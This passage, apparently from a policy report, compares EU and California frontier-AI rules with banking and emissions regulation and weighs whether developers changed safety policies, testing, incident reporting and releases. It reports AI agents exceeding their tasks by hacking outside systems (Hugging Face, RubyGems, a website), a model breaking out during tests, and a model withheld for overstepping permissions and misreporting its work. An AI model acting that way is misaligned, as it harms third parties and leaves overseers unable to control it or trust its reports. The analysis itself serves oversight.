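| A floor the firm does not set | Yes, the emission limit | Yes, since the 2017 reforms | None in the planning duty | A few minimum steps, no limit on risk |

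#### A measurable outcome

Regulators can already measure some things about foundation models, such as whether a test environment is sealed or how often a known attack gets past a filter. Like a bank's records of ordinary loans, these measurements are informative about common problems but much less so about a disaster that has never happened. Bank supervisors learned from the 2008 crisis that reported ratios were unreliable, but AI regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which developer underestimated the risk.

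The banks agreed on ranking, and experts may similarly be able to agree that one AI model is more dangerous than another even if they can't estimate how likely either is to cause harm. A law could then require stronger safeguards for the more dangerous model. The European code already uses reference models this way, though a reference model, like the banks' median, may not be safe enough.

#### A credible penalty

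In the 1970s, regulators could hardly use their power to keep a carmaker's products off the market, because closing factories would have hurt workers and customers as well as the company. This let carmakers press successfully for more time. The interim limits were more practical to enforce, because companies could meet them and had little excuse for failing to.

The European Commission's power to withdraw a model has the same weakness if the model has millions of users. A smaller order with a deadline would be easier to carry out. For example, the Commission could restrict a model's access to outside computer systems until the developer shows that its containment works.

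Penalties also need to grow with the damage. When EPA accused Volkswagen, American law allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, so the company faced up to roughly $18 billion for nearly half a million cars. California's cap under SB 53 stays the same however many users a developer has. The EU's maximum fine does grow with a large company's turnover.

#### A regulator that can check the firm's model

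The AI Office could copy the Basel Committee's comparison with fairly few resources. It could send every developer of the most capable models the same description and test results for an invented model, and ask which risk tier the model belongs in and what safeguards it needs. If one developer would release the model at once and another would keep it off the market, the AI Office would know where to ask questions, even before anyone agreed on the true risk.

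However, the Basel Committee warned that benchmarks from such an exercise could look like "safe harbour" estimates and lead to a general decline in caution. A developer that is stricter than average might relax its standards once it learned what its rivals do. The Committee also thought some diversity in how banks manage risk was desirable, because banks that all use the same methods may all make the same mistake. The AI Office could reduce the risk of declining caution by following up with the least cautious developers individually instead of publishing an average.

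Even then, the AI Office would know less than bank supervisors did. The supervisors could compare banks' estimates with decades of records on ordinary loans, and they visited 12 of the 32 banks to learn how the estimates were made. The AI Office can demand access to a model's parameters, but nobody can yet use them to predict how the model will behave in every situation.

#### A floor that the firm does not set

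The toxic-chemical laws show that requiring firms to plan can have some effect even without a required minimum, but firms that set their own goals may set low ones. The European code lets developers set their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so it lacks a required minimum, which was the most important protection that bank supervisors added in 2017.

Regulators can't copy the 72.5% floor directly, because it is a percentage of a standard calculation and no such calculation exists for AI risk. The leverage ratio is a better example because it applies regardless of the bank's own risk estimate. An equivalent for AI would require a short list of safeguards, such as outside testing, protection against theft and a sealed test environment, for every model above a compute threshold. A developer couldn't avoid them by rating its model as low-risk. The code contains some minimums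 of this kind, but signing it is voluntary.

A crude floor also has drawbacks. The leverage ratio treats a safe loan like a risky one, so a bank limited mainly by this ratio has a reason to choose the riskier loan. A floor tied to a compute threshold would be similarly blunt, because training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The floor should therefore supplement the developer's own assessment, as it does in banking.

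#### Too few developers to compare

Researchers will also find it harder to tell whether the AI rules work. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with different laws. The AI Act's extra duties cover only a few companies, and most of these sell the same models on both sides of the Atlantic. If they all test more carefully after 2025, researchers will have no comparable group of unregulated developers to help them tell whether the law was the reason.

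## What developers have changed since the rules applied

Since the EU's duties for new models began in August 2025, leading developers have published new safety documents, let some outside evaluators work inside the company, reported a serious incident to the European Commission and cancelled a major release. Legislators wanted conduct of this kind, but some of it would probably have happened without any new law, because the companies also had to consider customers, lawsuits, bad publicity and promises they had already made.

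### How to tell whether a law was the reason

A change in conduct is good evidence of a law's effect if it came after the duty began, was larger among the companies the duty covers, matched something specific in the law, and has no better explanation. Suppose developers who signed the European code increased outside testing from two weeks to four after August 2025. If developers who hadn't signed made the same change, the code was probably not the reason.

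The date of a change is limited evidence of what caused it, because companies prepare for laws before they apply and these laws took effect in stages. An improvement in spring 2026 could be a late response to the EU's duties, a response to California's SB 53, which took effect that January, or preparation for the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers in August.

Finding a comparison group is even harder. Meta refused to sign the code, but it must comply with the AI Act and presumably with SB 53, so comparing it with the signatories shows at most the effect of signing. DeepSeek hasn't signed either, and its home market is China, but it differs from Google or OpenAI in many other ways. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those that already had good procedures had the least reason to refuse.

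Voluntary promises are the main alternative to the law as an explanation for the safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish policies for severe risks. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Several did so long before the EU's duties began, including Cohere, which later signed the code, and the South Korean company NAVER, which isn't among the signatories. The law therefore doesn't explain why these policies exist, though it may have changed what is in them.

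Voluntary promises had a mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had promised the American government in 2023. On average they earned about half the available points, and only 17% for protecting their models' parameters from theft. The scores rely on public information, so they may understate the security of companies that choose not to describe it. The European code is most precise about security, so a law could add a good deal here, but outsiders have no later figures to compare with these.

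Comparing old and new models from the same company may show the rules' effect more clearly. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. If a developer documents its new models much better than the old ones it still sells, publicity and general goodwill are poor explanations, because they would apply to both. Better record-keeping over time could still explain part of the gap.

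### Policies and reports

The best evidence that law changed a developer's document comes from OpenAI. The company says it wrote its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework to serve as both the safety policy California requires and the public summary of its framework under the European code. The new document includes risk tiers for loss of control in general, whereas the older Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for only one part of that risk, AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI still calls the older policy its foundation, so it is hard to see why it would have written a second one without the laws.

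The code requires signatories to set measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks, which the new document does not fully do. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, arguing that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. By September the company had also released new models without publishing their tiers, which was the basis for the Midas Project's second complaint.

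The training-data summary is a simpler test of compliance, because developers can produce one without measuring a model's danger. The Act requires them to publish a summary of the data they used, on a form the Commission supplies. A year after the duty began, many had given only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the gaps may concern older models, whose developers have until 2027 to comply. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone during that first year, and the gaps suggest that several developers treated the duty as optional until it could.

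In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted companies that hadn't published the form or hadn't answered informal requests. If the missing summaries for newer models appear in the months after those letters, the timing will suggest that companies published them because of enforcement, since few customers or journalists were demanding them.

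Developers weakened other policies while the laws were taking effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. All but Meta had signed the code, so signing made no visible difference here.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. No developer scored above 35%, and the lowest scored 8%. A developer that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored only 52%.

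That last figure is a reason for caution about using industry practice as a legal benchmark. Even if the AI Office persuaded every developer to match its best competitor on every point, their policies would still earn only about half the points on a scale built from older industries. The study covers what companies wrote, so it can't show whether they tested their models accordingly. Apparently, no one has yet published a full comparison of developers' conduct with the code's measures.

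### What the indices can show

Two regular indices compare developers more broadly. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models. Academic researchers collected public information and let the companies dispute their scores. For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves. Only a public ranking backed the request, but 14 companies submitted reports, and some disclosed facts they had never published before.

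The average score then fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published four months after the EU's duties began. The researchers had added new indicators and companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but they show no quick rise in public openness under the AI Act. Developers give much of the information the Act newly requires to the AI Office instead of the public, so the index can't count it.

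The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel uses public data and information that the companies provide, according to *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Anthropic received the highest grade of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition, a C+ with a score of 2.66.

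| Developer | Signed the code's safety chapter | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | 1st (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | 2nd (2.28) |
| Google | Yes | 41 | 3rd (2.01) |
| Meta | No | 31 | 4th |
| xAI | Yes | 14 | 7th (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | 8th (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | 18 | 9th |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked signatories of the code first, second, third, seventh and last, and companies that hadn't signed fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth. Changes in rank over the seven months since the previous edition fit even less well with the idea that signing matters. Meta rose from sixth to fourth without signing, while xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. The three leaders had detailed safety policies before the code existed, which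 probably explains their ranks better than their signatures do.

The grades combine technical work with governance and transparency, and a different panel might weigh these differently. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't measure how safely a model behaves. The institute also publishes the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. If Meta improved because it was unhappy with ranking sixth, the index itself is one of the rival explanations for the improvement.

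### Testing and outside access

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in July 2026 because it ran a broader range of tests and used a more varied group of outside testers. The European code covers OpenAI and requires independent external testing, so this is a change in the right direction. But METR was already testing OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025, around the time the duties began, and embedded evaluators gained deeper access in autumn 2026, after the hacking incidents.

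Meta also gives outside testers some access. It took part in METR's exercise early in 2026 alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although it had never promised to follow the code. Almost no public information exists on whether outsiders test DeepSeek's models before release, so DeepSeek can't be compared with the others on this point.

The AI Office should know more, because it has received developers' reports since 2025, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are putting it into practice. Yet in August 2026 the Office still had to ask some developers how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It didn't ask others because it already knew them well from its talks with them, so it apparently knows much more about some companies than others.

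Even officials get less information about models that stay inside a company. Kwon and Casper note that a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report when it puts a model on the market, while for internal models the main document is the developer's general framework. The developer also decides which later changes are important enough to require a new assessment. Developers could therefore have increased or decreased their testing of unreleased models with little sign of it in the documents regulators read.

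### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI's notice to the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack is the clearest case of a developer using a procedure that the law created. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both developers had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. This contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

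Few other laws could have prompted the notice. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added its own reporting requirement, but Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it probably did not cover the hack. Even if it did, they add, a report would need little more than the date and a short summary.

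Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required the notice. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that it did, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the duty probably didn't apply to this one, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI therefore reported the incident even though it had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to.

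That could mean an unclear duty made the company cautious, which would be a success for the law. The Commission had also made reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But Hugging Face had itself found the attack, and OpenAI could hardly expect its part to stay secret. By 24 July executives at other AI companies were publicly demanding details, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI might well have told Brussels even without a legal duty.

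OpenAI's treatment of less famous incidents is more informative, because the company had less reason to expect them to become public. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had not sent the AI Office a formal report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum.

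These omissions don't prove a breach, because the Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents and is rather vague about how serious they must be. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Euractiv infers that the company interprets its reporting duty narrowly. The pattern suggests that the law can get a developer to report an incident the public will hear about, but it is much less clear that it can get a developer to report one that only the developer knows about.

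OpenAI disclosed further cases on 16 September and announced an internal framework for reporting such problems faster. The Commission's earlier public warning to developers to take reporting seriously probably contributed, as did the company's embarrassment over the researchers' findings.

Little is publicly known about how other developers compare. Anthropic, a signatory, told the Commission about its own incidents. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Meta's Muse Spark also broke through to outside systems during tests. Whether Meta notified the AI Office is apparently not public, but Meta would have to report a serious incident even without signing the code. DeepSeek has no publicly known incident of this kind, which could mean that none happened or that nobody outside the company has looked.

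### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stays within the task it has permission to do and one of whether it truthfully reports what it has done.

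OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra 6.1 gives legislators a strong example of a developer acting on a bad test result. But Jain referred to the company's own standard, and no official had ordered the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it "seemingly unilateral" and objected to a private company making it at all.

The law could still have influenced OpenAI's internal discussions. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. SB 53 makes that promise binding, and the European code contains a similar rule. Once OpenAI's staff had concluded that the risk was too high, releasing the model would have broken California law. A safety team can use that argument to oppose a release, whereas a chief executive can make an exception to a purely voluntary policy.

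However, the law left OpenAI to judge whether the results were acceptable. No rule specifies how much deception is too much, and the company calls the relevant tiers exploratory. Managers determined to launch could have described the same results as acceptable with extra monitoring. The law could have changed the outcome only by changing OpenAI's judgement or its willingness to act on that judgement.

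Ordinary business reasons also explain much of the decision. Customers who let an agent work on their software don't want it to exceed its instructions and misreport what it did, so GPT-6.1 may have been a worse product. After the summer's hacks, another incident with a model that OpenAI knew to be deceptive would have been very hard to defend in court, and California's Attorney General was already investigating the company. Such liability is legal pressure, but it comes from older laws and would exist without SB 53 or the AI Act.

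The announcement is less likely to have been a publicity stunt. Jackson notes that it came just before OpenAI's developer event, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI accepted a real commercial loss, but the loss was short-lived because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The decision came after the duties began and matched what they require. It can't meet the other two conditions, because it concerns one model at one company and has several plausible explanations. OpenAI had also held models back when no such law existed. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and it released the model in stages over the following months.

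Internal records could help show whether the law influenced the decision on GPT-6.1. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risk acceptable, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group. The AI Office could ask for the equivalent records on GPT-6.1 and check whether anyone argued for a release, who answered them, and whether a legal duty came up before or after the decision. If lawyers were involved only in reviewing the press statement, the law probably had little influence on the decision.

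Governments played a clearer role in some earlier restrictions. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's abilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over national security concerns about hacking. These interventions changed developers' behavior within weeks and without any evaluation standard, but they didn't rely on the AI Act or SB 53.

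OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards) in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause came directly after the Hugging Face hack, and neither law clearly requires one. Meta and DeepSeek have apparently announced no comparable decisions, but with so few cases the difference may be due to chance.

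### When documents change and practice doesn't

Symbolic compliance means an organisation adopts the documents, job titles and committees that a law calls for while working much as before. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described it in American employers' responses to civil rights law. Many employers created anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked.

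A foundation-model developer could do the same without lying. It might appoint a risk officer, write three risk tiers for hacking and file every report on time, but never let any of this affect a release date. Process duties are particularly open to this problem because documents are the easiest thing for an inspector to check. The best sign that a procedure is real is that it sometimes leads to a decision the company would rather have avoided. By that measure, OpenAI's tests had real consequences in September, whatever role the law played, while its unpublished risk tiers look more like paperwork.

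Research on the wider industry gives some reason for concern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems, on subjects from fairness and privacy to safety. Practitioners had become more aware of the issues, companies had made responsible AI work more professional and routine, and more of them used toolkits and guidelines. But staff still often lacked the training and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools didn't fit their particular products. Formal procedures may have spread faster than the ability to carry them out.

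The review can't show what the new laws have done, because it stops in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began. It also covers many kinds of company, few of them comparable to OpenAI or Google. Its evidence is mostly what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a poor way to detect symbolic compliance, because an employee may sincerely believe in a procedure that never changes a decision.

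Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators favour rules that staff can put into practice, and that they prioritise real accountability over procedural compliance. They also think the prospect of regulation can encourage companies to build their expertise. If so, part of the laws' effect came before the duties applied, and a comparison that starts in August 2025 will miss it.

### What the evidence supports in each group

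The new laws are most likely to have prompted the documents, fairly likely to have prompted OpenAI's incident notice, and least likely to have affected decisions about releasing models.

| Group | Strongest sign of the law's influence | Main reason for doubt | Likely role of the new laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and model reports | OpenAI wrote a document expressly for the new laws, with broader loss-of-control tiers than its older policy | Most developers already had policies, and many data summaries were thin or missing | Clear for the content of some documents, unproven for practice |
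| Testing and outside access | Signatories use outside testers, as the code requires | Access began earlier, grew most after the hacks, and Meta gives some too | Plausible but small so far |
| Incident notification | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office | OpenAI could hardly expect its part in the hack to stay secret, and it didn't formally report two lesser-known incidents | Probable for prominent incidents, doubtful for others |
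| Delaying or withholding models | OpenAI's legally binding policy bars a release at unacceptable risk | The company set its own bar and had commercial and liability reasons | Possible, with no direct evidence |
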